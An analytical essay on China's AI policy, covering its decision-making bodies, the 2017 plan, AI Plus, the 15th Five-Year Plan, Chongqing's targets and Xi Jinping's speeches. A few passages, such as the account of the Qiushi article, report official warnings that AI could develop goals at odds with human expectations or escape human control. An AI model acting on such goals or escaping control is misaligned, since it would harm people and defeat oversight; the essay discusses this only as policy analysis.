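# China's AI ambitions, and what outsiders can know about how its leaders see AI

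## The question, and who decides AI policy in China

The Chinese government has treated artificial intelligence as a national priority since 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The emphasis has grown since. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the term AI appears 52 times in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national development plan for 2026 to 2030, roughly five times as often as in the previous plan. The new plan also has a chapter on computing power.

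Much less is public about what China's leaders think AI will become. Specialists who read largely the same documents come to opposite conclusions. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, thinks the leaders see AI as a powerful general technology like electricity or the internet. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, as one of their top projects. Leaders who expected AGI soon would be preparing for a sharp break with the past.

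Foreign governments have already based policy on guesses about the answer. Chan writes that officials in Washington reasoned about AGI much as an earlier generation reasoned about the atomic bomb, believing that the balance of power would collapse if China got there first. That reasoning became a key argument for restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China. If Chinese leaders do not think this way, the restrictions still hamper Chinese industry, but they respond to a race for AGI that Beijing has not ordered, and they might provoke one. The prospects for agreement depend on the same guesses. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks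 includes this. The value of such an understanding depends partly on what Xi thinks AI will be able to do. Chinese officials say little about their views, which makes the guessing worse. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *What is AGI*, describes an "information vacuum" that Americans fill with their own assumptions, even that of a secret Chinese Manhattan Project.

### Four questions that get confused

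"How Chinese leaders perceive AI" covers four separate matters: how powerful they think AI will become, how soon, what they fear from it, and what they aim to do. Writers easily mix these up, partly because the American debate tends to combine them. For example, ChinaTalk, another newsletter, staged a debate in early 2025 on whether China was racing to AGI, and defined "AGI-pilled" as believing that AI will likely surpass people at essentially all mental work within years, and that this justifies large-scale investment. This definition combines a view about AI's power, a view about timing and a spending policy.

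A Chinese official could accept the view about power and reject the rest. He might expect AI to outdo people at everything around 2050 and meanwhile spend the budget on factory robots. A colleague might regard AI as better software and still be very worried about deepfakes.

In November 2026, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The English phrase usually refers to AI that improves itself at an accelerating pace, though some Chinese readers take the original as a looser "intelligence burst". The warning clearly expresses fear of AI, and it implies that AI could become powerful, since a weak technology could not threaten human survival. But it does not forecast when this might happen, and it leaves the government's aim unclear.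 The article does not call for slowing down, as the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*. A government with this fear might slow its laboratories, or it might hurry them so that it controls the most advanced systems.

### Words for the technology, and a test for belief

AGI has no settled meaning in China. Chinese laboratories define it as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the country's main AI conference. Geopolitechs adds that even a single company often has no shared definition. The official Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also simply mean general-purpose AI.

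Superintelligence is a stronger term, meaning AI that is far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. The word is now ambiguous in English as well, because the US government also uses "super intelligence" as a name for advanced AI in general. VOA, the American state broadcaster, shortens it to "SI" and tells its readers that this is what most people call AI. An American announcement about "super intelligence" may therefore have nothing to do with AI that surpasses people.

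A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. The leading Chinese companies favour open-weight releases. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026), a Chinese-language essay, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, all released with full weights. Neither the company nor the government can recall a model once its weights are public.

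Ministers can easily praise AI whatever they believe, so analysts look for costly signals, which are acts that would be expensive or risky for someone who did not hold the belief they suggest. Chan applies this reasoning by asking what a government sprinting towards AGI would do. He expects it would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get, pool the country's scattered computing power, and stop companies from giving away their best models. As of February 2026, he found the Chinese government doing none of these things. It was rationing imported chips to protect domestic chipmakers, treating a national computing network as a long-term project, and promoting open models.

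Turning away good chips is better evidence of leaders' views than a speech, but it is evidence more of when they expect AGI than of how powerful they think it will be. It would be reckless if they expected AGI in two years, but prudent if they expected it in fifteen and wanted to have a chip industry by then that Washington could not cut off.

### Who decides

The Communist Party decides AI policy in China, and the ministries fill in the details and carry it out. Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), the most detailed recent account of the system, describes how the Party exercises control through direct reporting lines and through Party committees inside state bodies. A 2018 restructuring strengthened that control, in what CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls a significant redistribution of authority from the State Council to the Party.

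Xi Jinping leads the party as general secretary. Below him are the Politburo Standing Committee, which has seven members, and the wider Politburo, which had 24 in about 2023, according to the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. These bodies set direction and almost never deal with technical detail. Their best-known discussions of AI take place at study sessions, closed meetings where experts brief the leaders and Xi then speaks. Paul Triolo, a China analyst writing in DigiChina's *Forum* about the April 2025 session, says the leaders use these meetings to learn about a sector, and Xi uses them to signal the direction he wants it to take. Outsiders receive only the official summary, called a readout.

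The Central Science and Technology Commission is the Party body that should matter most for long-range judgements about AI, but outsiders know little about it. The Party created it in 2023 and did not disclose who led it until June 2024, when state media named Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee and executive vice-premier. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, took the appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more. Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, instead emphasised that Ding was the only engineer on the Standing Committee and had spent nearly two decades in materials research and science administration in Shanghai. Both explanations could be true, but neither shows what Ding or Xi expects from AI.

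Goodrich worked out from scattered local and ministry notices that the commission seems to meet quarterly, approves national laboratories and research "megaprojects", and reviews science spending. He found almost no public reference to it in connection with AI or semiconductors, though he thought it was almost certainly working on both in private. Ding does speak about AI in public. At a summit in Fuzhou in April 2026, he stressed self-reliance and open international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026). Those remarks were meant for a mixed audience and may or may not resemble what the commission discusses.

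The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, turns Party direction into government programmes. It issued both major AI development plans, the first in 2017 and the second, AI Plus, in August 2025. AI Plus aims to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. The agencies under the State Council issue nearly all the binding rules.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has gained the most influence over AI policy. Its role was limited until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and exposed what Sheehan calls an alarming gap with the United States. The leadership then apparently gave it the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries, though no public document announced this. Sheehan has heard that one of the agency's vice-chairs runs a cross-government working group, but cannot confirm it. The visible sign of the new role is that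 the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023. It also leads on AI Plus and has a large say over computing infrastructure and data.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator. It wrote the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, and it runs the registration and testing that models must pass before release. For most of the time it has regulated AI, its concern was that AI might produce or spread politically unwelcome material. Over the past two years or so, the CAC and the standards and cybersecurity bodies under it have also begun to address cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer direct or stop. The agency is close to the top leadership because it also serves as the office of a Party commission that Xi once chaired and that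 his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and much of the technical work on standards and testing, and it co-signs the CAC's rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology was the key agency from 2017 to early 2020 in the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) timeline, and probably the lead author of the 2017 plan. Since 2023 it has served as the office of the science commission. It is now less involved in regulation and more involved in advising the leadership on where science is heading, so a considered official view of AGI, if one exists, may well have passed through it.

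The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing models for cyber vulnerabilities. Its minister, Chen Yixin, also warns about AI in public. VandeHei reports that in September 2026 he spoke of "cognitive warfare against China" and of threats to political, institutional and ideological security. VandeHei concludes that the regime worries most about AI being used against it. That may be right, but an agency's warnings are evidence of its remit as well as of the beliefs of the people above it. Worrying about such threats is a security minister's job, and the CAC's early rules likewise focused on online content because that was the CAC's responsibility.

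Sheehan labels parts of his map informed speculation. Some of the lines of control on it are only formal, and others operate in practice without appearing in any document.

### How authority runs through documents

Chinese official texts have two rankings, one legal and one political, and they do not match. In the legal ranking, according to course material from the University of Würzburg, the national legislature makes laws, the State Council issues regulations, ministries issue "provisions" or "measures", and provinces and large cities make local rules. Notices, decisions and opinions fall outside this ranking and lack the force of law, according to Climate Policy Radar, a database of laws and policies. Yet AI Plus, the most important AI programme of recent years, is an "opinion". The Würzburg material describes this practice as "governance by document", in which the Party and the State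 Council steer officials through such texts because they can issue them much faster than laws. A company may have more to fear from a CAC measure, but the political ranking is more useful for understanding the leadership's intentions.

Decisions of the Party's Central Committee and the words of Xi rank highest among China's policy texts. The current five-year plan shows how this order works. The Central Committee first adopted a proposal that told officials to carry out AI Plus comprehensively and "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications", as translated by Geopolitechs in *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. The government then drafted the plan itself, which follows the Party's recommendations, according to its opening lines in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan*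 (2021) explains that the government has used the label "outline" for the longest and most authoritative versions of its plans. Ministry notices and local measures come next, and each is supposed to put the higher texts into practice.

A phrase used near the top therefore counts for more, because everyone below has to act on it or at least repeat it. Goodrich found that provincial science commissions consistently cited Xi's slogans on research in their meetings. If ten provinces use the same slogan, an outsider has roughly one piece of evidence about Xi and very little about the provinces. New wording that starts lower down is also hard to interpret, because local officials want to attract investment. Anhui province, one of the Jamestown Foundation's examples of the spread of AGI policy, co-hosted a contest in 2023 for "general AI" projects, with subsidies for some winners that set up in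 the province. The label may reflect a belief about the future of intelligence, or it may have been chosen to attract companies.

Commentary in state and Party media comes last, and it is plentiful. Some pieces deserve close reading because they explain a decision from above. ChinaTalk observes that the Party press regularly clarifies major announcements after they are made. Other pieces are one expert's opinion. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts from a *People's Daily* commentator's interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that safety should be the top priority. A note added that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. In November Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank with links to the state security apparatus, wrote on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper that technology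 was advancing faster than institutions. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) summarises his remedy, a national network that would use AI to detect threats. His position makes the article worth noticing, but it is a proposal from below the ministries.

It is harder to tell whose view the *Qiushi* warning about human survival represents. The journal belongs to the Party's centre, and Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, considers the passage the strongest language on existential risk yet to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view. The same words would carry more weight in a Central Committee decision or a speech by Xi, because ministries would have to act on them.

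## National plans and their targets

Ministries have to act on national plans, which describe the government's aims for AI in detail. The three most important are the 2017 AI plan, AI Plus from 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan from 2026.

### The 2017 plan

The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". The timing fits his account, but the matches were probably not the only cause of the plan. The Obama White House had published reports on AI in October 2016, and the State Council justified its plan by citing international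 competition and the need for new sources of growth.

The plan had three stages. By 2020, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI technology and its uses, and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, it was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications, with a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030, it was to lead in theory, technology and applications, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation. The core industry would be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, and related industries more than 10 trillion.

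"Leading" here meant a rank among countries. The plan didn't set a level of AI capability for any of its dates, so China could in principle reach the 2030 goal with fairly limited AI, as long as no other country had anything better. The State Council also acknowledged that China lacked original theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan is therefore good evidence that the leadership wanted to overtake every other country, but it gives little indication of what they thought AI would be able to do in 2030.

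The industry figures are hard to use as well. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's account of the March 2026 legislative session, reports that NDRC head Zheng Shanjie cited a projection that month that AI-related output would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The State Council had used the same number in 2017. The forecast may have been a good one, or officials may have kept the figure and adjusted what they count as AI-related.

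### AI Plus

With AI Plus, the government turned its attention to getting AI used. The slogan had appeared briefly in the premier's 2024 work report. In August 2025 the State Council (2025) expanded it into a programme covering six fields:

- **Science and technology:** large models for scientific research, and faster conversion of discoveries into products.
- **Industry:** AI in factories, farming and services, and new companies built around AI from the start.
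- **Consumption:** AI phones, cars, robots and wearable devices, and services such as digital companions.
- **People's livelihoods:** work, schooling, health care and care of the elderly.
- **Governance:** city management, public security, government paperwork and pollution monitoring.
- **Global cooperation:** open-source technology, help for poorer countries and a larger role for the United Nations.

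The State Council then listed eight kinds of support: better models, data, computing power, places to test applications, open-source communities, talent, law and finance, and security. For example, it encouraged universities to give students course credit for open-source work and asked for management systems that tolerate failed trials.

By 2027, China is supposed to have combined AI deeply with all six fields. The only numerical targets are for the adoption rate of new smart devices and agents, which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth by 2030, and by 2035 the country should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

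The State Council's figures of 70% for 2027 and 90% for 2030 are targets for the *yingyong pujilü* (应用普及率), roughly "adoption in use", of new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and the like. English-language summaries often turn them into a promise that AI will reach 70% of key sectors, or 90% of the economy, but the State Council set no such target. Terminals are devices, and the State Council's examples include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home equipment and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. CSET's translation uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the Chinese term is the same for both. The summary on the government's English website, China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), correctly ties the 2027 figure to terminals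 and agents.

The State Council never specified whether the 70% is a share of people, households, companies or devices in use. If anyone with an AI phone counts as an adopter, China could get most of the way to the target as people replace their old phones. Reaching 70% by 2027 would be extraordinary if a company counts only when agents do a substantial part of its work.

Officials began to define the terms only after setting the target. In 2026 the industry ministry and other departments launched national standards that define an AI terminal, grade its intelligence and prescribe tests, according to the CCID research institute (2026). The standards help to decide which devices count, but not what the 90% is a share of. Chongqing, a south-western municipality of more than 30 million people, copied the 90% target into its own AI plan in July 2026. Chongqing's municipal government (2026) gave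 2025 levels for other indicators in the plan, but entered a dash for this one.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. Most of its AI content is in three chapters on "digital China", which cover, in order, the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, the use of AI, and rules. The title of the first repeats a phrase from the Party's earlier proposal for the plan, which Cao, Ling and colleagues (2025) quote in a Xinhuanet report on the digital economy. Chips and robots appear in other parts of the plan.

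The government promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* notes that the plan does not explain what these measures are. A commentary published at the same time in the Central Party School's newspaper hints at them by citing American and European chip laws as examples of governments using legislation, huge subsidies and local-content rules. None of the documents from the March session announced a large new subsidy programme, but the premier's work report named semiconductors a "pillar industry", a label that Trivium expects to bring more subsidies, cheap credit and government orders.

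The plan continues a policy of concentrating data centres in national hubs and linking them into one network. Officials are supposed to monitor computing capacity across the country, match users to it, place data centres near clean electricity and make computing cheaper for small firms. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, writing in DigiChina's forum on the plan, sees this as an effort to get more out of scarce chips. Local governments had rushed to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or customers. The central government now wants more control over where data centres are built.

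The plan also tells officials to "study the case for" (*lunzheng*, 论证) building ultra-large AI computing clusters, the kind a country would need to train the biggest models. This wording commits the government only to a feasibility study.

The section on models covers basic theory, new architectures and more efficient ways to train and run models. It supports both general-purpose models and models for particular industries, as well as several parallel lines of research, including agents and systems that handle text, images and sound together. It also includes an instruction for researchers to explore paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the phrase that can mean AGI.

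The plan lists robots among its strategic emerging industries. A separate list of future industries, which are meant to become new sources of growth, includes embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot), quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and 6G. In industry, the government wants smart factories, AI tools for small firms and national sites for testing applications. It is more careful about its own offices, where it wants large models introduced "safely, steadily and in an orderly way". In the governance chapter, it promises better laws, registration of algorithms, safety assessments and a system for managing risks throughout the life of an AI product.

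AI is far more prominent in the 15th plan than in the 14th, which covered 2021 to 2025, although counts of the mentions differ. Martin Chorzempa, in DigiChina's forum, finds six in the earlier plan, but *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* puts the new plan's total at 30 instead of 52. The plans' structure is a better guide. The contents list of the 14th plan has chapters on the digital economy, digital society, digital government and the "digital ecosystem", but none on computing power, algorithms and data. The newsletter concludes that the 14th plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the 15th treats it as something to deploy. It also finds much more on governance in the new plan. Trivium highlights a promised framework for the "reasonable use" of AI training data, which could open some of the state's vast data holdings to Chinese developers.

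Much less is new compared with AI Plus. The same newsletter observes that many formulations are almost word for word the same, and a comparison of the two texts confirms this. Both include more efficient training methods, standardised cloud computing services, and government services in which AI identifies what people need and processes the paperwork. The main list of fields now includes culture, while consumption and global cooperation have moved elsewhere. The 70% and 90% targets do not appear in the running text of the AI chapters. As with provinces that repeat a slogan, the two documents are therefore largely one piece of evidence about the leadership's views. The repetition does show that the policy was kept in the country's most important plan and given a higher rank.

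### How a target becomes a project

Ministries usually turn the State Council's plans into specific tasks. The State Council had asked in general terms for AI in every stage of production. In December 2025 eight central bodies, including the industry ministry (MIIT), the NDRC, the internet regulator and the agency that supervises state-owned companies, agreed on MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which they published the next month. It includes measurable tasks, such as selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises," in CSET's translation.

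Local governments then compete to do more. In its AI Plus action plan of December 2025, Chongqing promised an adoption rate above 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and above 80% by 2027. Chinese officials call this habit *cengceng jiama* (层层加码), or raising the target at each level. The city also assigned every task to named departments. The executive vice-mayor convenes the group in charge, and its office is in the city's development and reform commission, much as the NDRC coordinates AI Plus nationally.

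Central and local governments use subsidies and performance reviews to encourage AI adoption. Chongqing offers vouchers for renting computing power and is considering similar ones for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies often charge. If a state-owned firm in the city books its AI spending as research, the city counts that spending as profit in the firm's performance review, so it does not make managers look worse. The central government has added AI devices to its 2026 subsidies for consumer goods, according to Trivium China. This supports Chinese manufacturers and should also help the government reach the adoption rate it has promised.

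Officials' careers are also at stake, because the Party controls appointments and superiors review local leaders against the targets they set. Scholars disagree about how much results count for promotion compared with loyalty and connections, and the AI Plus text doesn't link the adoption rate to anyone's career. But the unwanted data centres that Schaefer describes show how strongly officials can respond to a numerical target, even when it leads them to build the wrong thing.

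Chongqing's plan of July 2026 shows which numbers bind them. It has 13 indicators, including these:

| Indicator in Chongqing's plan | 2025 | 2030 target | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity available for scheduling (petaflops) | 30,000 | 150,000 | Expected |
| High-quality datasets | 85 | 5,000 | Expected |
| AI companies | 392 | 1,000 | Expected |
| Adoption rate of AI devices, agents and similar applications | none given | 90% | Expected |
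| Core industries of the intelligent economy (yuan) | none given | 250 billion | Expected |
| Unlawful content in training data | none given | at most 5% | Binding |
| Model outputs that pass content checks | none given | at least 90% | Binding |

In Chinese planning, the government hopes to reach an "expected" target mostly through the market, while a "binding" target is an obligation on the government itself. Chongqing's targets for growth and adoption are all expected, and its only two binding targets concern content. An official there has some room to explain a disappointing adoption rate, but much less if the city's models produce forbidden material.

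The central government has some ways of checking what happens locally. In the eastern city of Hefei, a team from the National Bureau of Statistics surveyed 200 manufacturers about their use of AI and the obstacles they face. Wei (2026) reports the results in the bureau's newspaper, judging that AI has brought marked improvements and crediting the city's support policies. Such a survey is more useful than a city's own claims, although an official newspaper has little reason to emphasize failures.

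The national "application pilot bases" show how a sentence in a national policy becomes a project. A pilot base is for testing products that work in the laboratory but are not ready for wide use. For AI, it offers companies in one industry shared data, models and facilities for trials. In August 2025 the State Council called for a number of these bases in one sentence of AI Plus. In December Chongqing promised to speed up work on one for human resources, and made three city departments responsible for this and related work on models. The national commitment to build pilot bases entered the Five-Year Plan in March 2026.

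By July the Chongqing base had a national title and a detailed purpose, to help companies develop models that analyse jobs and match workers to them. The city expects the results to include recruitment software, an assistant for headhunters and tools for regulating employment agencies. It is also planning bases for medical insurance, city management, public security, river shipping and robotics. In its July plan, the city still describes the human resources base as something to build, so it is too early to know whether the software will work well.

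In under a year, a general instruction from the State Council had become a plan for recruitment software in Chongqing. The State Council needed only to believe that testing sites would be useful, and Chongqing had an industry it wanted to promote, so nobody involved needed an opinion on how powerful AI would become.

### What the plans show about expectations

The plans are reliable evidence of the government's priorities and of what officials will have to answer for. They are weaker evidence of beliefs, partly because so many people shape them. An undated consultation draft from Chongqing's development and reform commission appears to be an earlier version of the city's July plan. The draft had "AI Plus" in its title and put applications before research. The final version dropped the "Plus" and put research first. Research institutes may have lobbied for this, or an editor may have preferred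 the more conventional order. An analyst who had seen only one version could easily have drawn a confident conclusion about what Chongqing cares about most.

More people work on national plans, which have to serve ministries, provinces, companies, investors and foreign governments at once, and vague language helps with this. In DigiChina's forum, Ben Murphy of CSET finds that the Five-Year Plan has many aspirations but few specifics. For instance, it offers companies more data from state-funded science without specifying which companies will get it or how much.

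Many analysts nevertheless infer from the emphasis on adoption that the leadership has modest expectations of AI and sees it chiefly as a way to improve factories and public services. In the same forum, Johanna Costigan argues that the government has steered attention towards existing AI and away from a possible future AGI. The targets give this reading some support. AI Plus sets dates for the spread of devices and agents but none for a research breakthrough, although the 2017 plan set dates for breakthroughs in AI theory.

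But a government can pursue adoption and frontier research together, and both documents cover the two. Chorzempa points out that the US government's AI Action Plan also aims to speed up both. Few people would conclude from its passages on adoption that Washington expects little from AI. Adoption is also much easier to plan. The government can subsidise phones and tell hospitals to use AI, but it cannot guarantee a scientific discovery by 2027. Similarly, Schaefer thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip research but can do a lot to organise data centres. A five-year plan will therefore tend to emphasise adoption, whatever its authors believe about AI.

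I find this reply mostly convincing, with one reservation: chips are scarce.

Hardware that is running an assistant in a hospital cannot also train a larger model. Leaders who expected a decisive breakthrough soon would have reason to put training first, and neither document does. The Five-Year Plan only calls for officials to study the case for giant clusters. This may mean that leaders don't expect a breakthrough soon, but they might instead expect it to come more from better methods than from larger clusters. The plan's support for several lines of research would fit that second explanation.

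The State Council opens AI Plus by promising "revolutionary leaps" in the productive forces and profound changes in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, such changes replace one form of society with another. The State Council may have meant this literally, but officials also use such phrases to show that a policy is important.

The Five-Year Plan's general economic targets are more informative, because they show what kind of future the government is preparing for. The targets are growth "within a reasonable range", urban unemployment below 5.5%, and GDP per person in 2035 at twice the 2020 level. They would be strange if the planners expected AI to take over most mental work by the early 2030s, since that might completely change both growth and unemployment. They fit much better with AI as a strong but gradual boost to the economy. However, Xi had already raised the idea of doubling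 the economy by 2035 before ChatGPT, in 2020, and dropping it now would be embarrassing. The unemployment ceiling is also as much a promise to the public as a forecast. A leader who privately expected an upheaval would have good reason to leave it out of a public plan.

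## Speeches by Xi Jinping and other leaders

A leader who expects AI to cause upheaval might leave that out of a public plan but still discuss it with colleagues. The official accounts of Politburo study sessions are the closest outsiders get to hearing such a discussion. The Politburo held sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025, and one on "future industries" in January 2026, in which Xi touched on the same dangers. Xi has also spoken about AI in public, most fully in Shanghai in July 2026.

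### How a study session works

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, typically in the afternoon after one of its full meetings. CSET's translators explain this routine in their notes to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xinhua's readout of the April 2025 session. An expert gives a lecture, the members discuss it, and then Xi speaks. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, introduced the format soon after he became Party leader in 2002.

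Party staff choose the lecturer and then work with him until the lecture matches the leader's priorities, according to an anonymous author in ChinaTalk. One professor, who spoke on historical materialism in 2013, said he had needed more than three months to prepare. Lecturers can go through as many as three dress rehearsals. The author concludes that the sessions mostly settle and broadcast views Xi already holds. Triolo's description of them as a way for leaders to learn may still be right for everyone else in the room, who can learn a good deal from a lecture even if Xi's staff approved it beforehand.

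If Xi's priorities determine the Politburo's agenda, the topics of its sessions are evidence of what he considers important. By early 2026 the current Politburo had devoted about a quarter of its sessions to technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026).

The Party publishes neither the lecture nor the discussion. Xinhua names the expert, reports that the members listened attentively, and summarises Xi's speech in a few paragraphs. Outsiders don't learn what the expert predicted, what anyone asked or whether anyone disagreed. The secrecy probably lets Politburo members ask basic questions without embarrassment and helps the leadership look united, while the short summary gives officials across the country approved wording to quote.

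A speech published in full is useful evidence because readers can see what Xi put first, how he connected his points and which word he chose for a danger. But he and his drafters write his public speeches for the public, whereas he gives closed speeches to a small group of people who run the country. The most useful texts are therefore the closed speeches that *Qiushi* prints months later, although its editors may have changed them and outsiders cannot check.

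### From the 2018 session to "future industries"

These are the main statements by Xi and by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who heads the Party's science commission:

| Date and occasion | Audience | On AI's power | On its dangers | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018, study session | Politburo | A strategic technology | Potential risks; AI must stay "safe, reliable and controllable" | Readout |
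| January 2025, Ding at Davos | Foreign executives and politicians | Like a fast car | Poor brakes; disorderly competition between countries | Public remarks |
| 25 April 2025, study session | Politburo | "Profoundly changing" work and life | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | Readout |
| 20 January 2026, Central Party School | Provincial and ministerial leaders | "Epoch-making", in press reports | Wasteful rushes into new technology | Readout, later a text in *Qiushi* |
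| 30 January 2026, study session | Politburo | Future industries in general are "disruptive" | Technology out of control | Readout, later a text in *Qiushi* |
| 8 July 2026, science conference | Scientists and engineers | Frontier technologies spreading faster | An increasingly evident "double-edged sword" | Quotations in *Qiushi* |
| 17 July 2026, World AI Conference | Foreign leaders, officials, companies | Comparable to steam, electricity and the internet; "thinking machines" | "Inherent and secondary" risks; loss of control | Full text the same day |
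| 18 November 2026, APEC CEO Summit | Business leaders | A source of growth | None in the passages on AI | Full text |
| 19 November 2026, APEC leaders' meeting | Heads of Asia-Pacific governments | An engine of innovation | None in the passage on AI | Full text |

Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture at a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018. Xi described AI there as a strategic technology leading a new industrial revolution, and likened it to the lead goose in a flock, which draws the others along. He also asked officials to study and prevent its potential risks.

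Ding spoke to a very different audience at Davos. According to press reports, he said that a driver cannot step on the accelerator with confidence unless he trusts the brakes. He also warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect. Ding's comparison to driving expressed concern about safety, but he also assumed that the driver wants to go fast. His warning about competition suited a government facing American limits on chip sales.

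By the April 2025 session, ChatGPT had appeared and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models close to the best American ones, but Xi's public description of AI's power had hardly changed. He still called AI a strategic technology at the forefront of an industrial revolution. He told officials to win superiority in it, master high-end chips and basic software, and concentrate on applications.

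Xi used stronger language about the dangers, calling the risks "unprecedented" and asking for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In DigiChina's forum on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, write that Chinese leaders had not used that adjective for AI's risks before. The readout also has a whole paragraph on safety, rather than the usual sentence or two, but it doesn't record Xi naming any particular risk. "Unprecedented" could refer to political content, privacy or bias, the main subjects of existing Chinese rules, or to threats to human survival, which Chinese standards bodies had begun to discuss.

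Helen Toner of CSET was more struck that the readout doesn't mention large language models, reasoning models or agents, let alone AGI. She thought the choice of lecturer pointed the same way, since Zheng Nanning is an older-generation researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, not the fields that were booming. ChinaTalk drew almost the opposite conclusion from the lecturers. Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and Gao had co-written a paper on the security risks of AGI, so Xi's chosen experts seemed closer to the Western scientists who warn about AI than to those who dismiss the warnings.

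The argument about Gao is weak, because his paper came out in 2021, three years after his lecture. Zheng has also worked on robotics and industrial automation, and the organisers may simply have wanted someone who could talk about AI in factories.

Xi reportedly used his strongest language about AI on 20 January 2026, in a speech to provincial and ministerial leaders. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, quotes him as calling AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and comparing it to the Industrial Revolution and the early internet. But Xinhua's summary of the speech does not mention AI. In it, Xi only asks officials to watch for changes in key factors such as the international situation and the new technological revolution. Even in the press report, he grouped AI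 with quantum computing and biotechnology, so he may not have been singling it out.

His warning that day was about money. He said officials must not "blindly or recklessly rush in all at once" and should fit new technologies to local conditions. Many in the audience ran provinces, some of which had built data centres that stood idle.

Ten days later Xi spoke to the Politburo about future industries. Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, gave the lecture. In Xinhua's readout, Xi tells officials to "guard against related risks". *Qiushi* printed the speech about four months later, and the newsletter Sinocism translated most of it as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). In the Chinese text, Xi lists risks of technology going out of control (*jishu shikong*, 技术失控),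 ethical failures and the misuse of data, and tells officials to prepare for them.

Xinhua had left out other blunt passages. In them, Xi demanded "extraordinary measures" against technological chokepoints, told local governments not to follow fashions and "burn money", and said that officials who did not understand new fields were like blind men feeling an elephant. The editors seem to have toned down the whole speech, which makes it less likely that they were hiding a special fear of AI.

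Xi's priorities ranged from quantum technology and nuclear fusion to brain-computer interfaces. AI was not the main subject, and the priorities included it only in its embodied form. He may well have been thinking of AI when he mentioned technology out of control, but the phrase could also apply to biology or nuclear engineering.

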